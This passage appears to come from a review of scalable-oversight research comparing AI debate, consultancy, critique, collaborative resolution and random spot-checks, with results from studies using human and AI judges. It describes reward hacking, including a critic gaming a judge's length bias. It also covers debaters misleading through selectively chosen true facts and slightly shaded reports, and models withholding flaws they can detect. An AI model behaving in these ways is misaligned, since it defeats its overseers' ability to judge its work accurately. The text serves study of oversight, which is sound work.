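In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of those views. Each person gave an answer, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. The AI systems could cite sources, and the judges could ask questions.

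Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy barely changed it, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Regrouping the published figures by whether the consultant was right shows two large effects that the consultancy average hides.

| | Sessions | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
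| Two debaters, one on each side | 448 | 63% | 70% |

Judges followed the consultant whether it was right or wrong, so the comparison with debate depends heavily on how often the consultant is right, which the researchers had set at about half. If judges behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, consultancy and debate would do equally well, and with a more accurate consultant, consultancy would do better. A person who wants help from a reliable AI today might do better with a single adviser. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how reliable the AI is, because its result doesn't depend on which answer the AI would have favoured, as long as one debater argues for the right one.

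Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63% to 56% and raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%. The difference between debate and consultancy was statistically significant only for the mainstream group.

#### Ten scientific discoveries

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. They chose participants so that about half held a mistaken general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% in the debate group and went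 from 51.3% to 48.8% in the consultancy group.

Accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount after debate, but only to 57.6%. The percentages imply that 92 people judged debates, and with that many judges, 57.6% is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. These judges also started ten points below the consultancy group, so they had more mistakes to correct. The final nine-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that debate can move people away from a mistaken belief than that it makes them good judges.

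Combining several judges' verdicts helped more. When the researchers weighted the judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate among themselves brought no further improvement.

Language models acting as judges gained less consistently. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. Results with AI judges, which are much cheaper to obtain, may therefore poorly predict how people would do.

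### How much debate is needed

A critique is like a debate in which the opponent speaks only once, and longer debates may add little. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve programming and logic problems and defend its solution, while a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The critic helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit.

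In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less once they had a critic's view. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. But the pattern fits how developers used GPT-4's code reviews. They also searched less once they had a list, and GPT-4 had found no more of the planted flaws than they could find themselves.

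### Debate as a source of training reward

Debate may also help developers train a model on a judge's approval. Wen and colleagues' experiments with human judges suggested that such training can make wrong answers more convincing without making the model right more often. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting mistakes in how its trainers measure success.

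In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

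Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, rewarded with the share of votes the solver lost. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

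The stability matters more than the extra two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop training.

In early runs, the critic exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but a short critique may not leave room to explain a subtle flaw. People have biases too, and nobody yet knows what limits a critic trained against human judges would need.

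### Honest debaters who choose their facts

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debate can mislead even when both debaters tell the truth and the judge reaches the right verdict. A correct answer usually has many true arguments for it, and a debater can choose which ones to use and how to frame them, and put them in a convenient order.

For example, two AI systems might debate whether a bridge needs repairs. It does, and the debater arguing for repairs wins by citing real cracks. But it cites only cracks in sections that one firm built, although there are just as many elsewhere. The judge reaches the right verdict but comes away with an unfair opinion of the firm.

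Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a mathematical model of debate, in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and its opponent can challenge any that are too far off. A debater can shade every report slightly, stay within the tolerance and still win. Each report reveals little about the hidden message, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small errors that lean in the same direction over many rounds, which leaves less room for shading but gives the judge more work. The result is theoretical and includes no data on how strongly such framing would affect people.

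### Agreement and step-by-step checks

Some researchers want AI systems to settle their disagreements before a judge decides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagreed, and allowed either to adopt the other's answer. Weaker models judging the outcome were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates. But the two models sometimes settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. A judge has little reason to object when both models agree.

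Another approach gives the judge small tasks that require no expertise. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as a speaker being free at a certain time, and checks it against the records. Because the choice is random, the AI that wrote the schedule can't steer the organiser away from a conflict.

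The number of checks needed depends on how many requirements fail. If 10 of 50 fail, 14 random checks will find at least one failure more than 95% of the time. If only one fails, the same chance of finding it takes 149 random checks, so checking all 50 in turn would be faster. Checkers also make mistakes. If they wrongly fail a sound requirement 2% of the time, a perfect schedule has only a 75% chance of passing all 14 checks. Arguments are harder to divide than schedules. In a 2020 experiment by William Saunders and others, people who each judged a single step of an argument disagreed widely, and their combined verdicts were unreliable.

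### Flaws that every AI omits

These methods ask different things of the person, and a flaw that no AI mentions can escape each of them in a different way.

| Method | What the person has to do | What happens to a flaw that no AI mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Critique | Judge each reported flaw (recognition), then look for others (recall) | The person has to find it after reading a list that points elsewhere |
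| Consultancy | Judge one answer (recognition) and think of questions that might expose a flaw (recall) | It comes up only if a question happens to touch on it |
| Debate | Choose between two answers (recognition) | If it affects both answers, the judge picks a wrong one either way |
| Collaborative resolution | Judge an agreed answer or the remaining point of dispute (recognition) | The AIs may agree on a wrong answer |
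| Random checks | Carry out one small check at a time | It stays hidden unless one of the possible checks covers it |

As with verifiers, adding more critics helps only if they make different mistakes. Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues each used one model for both sides of their debates, so the two sides probably shared many blind spots.

Debate may still help if a model can detect a flaw but doesn't report it, as OpenAI suspected of its early critique models, because the opposing debater gains by pointing it out. If neither debater can detect the flaw, rewarding the winner won't reveal it.

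Tests with planted flaws can't fully measure this risk. They show how often critics and people miss the kinds of flaw somebody thought to plant, but the flaws that every AI misses may be of other kinds.

Tufano and colleagues suggest that reviewers write their own comments before they see the AI's, then use the AI's review to add to them. This takes more time, and their experiment did not test it. But it would keep the reviewer searching the whole program, including the parts where no AI has found a problem.
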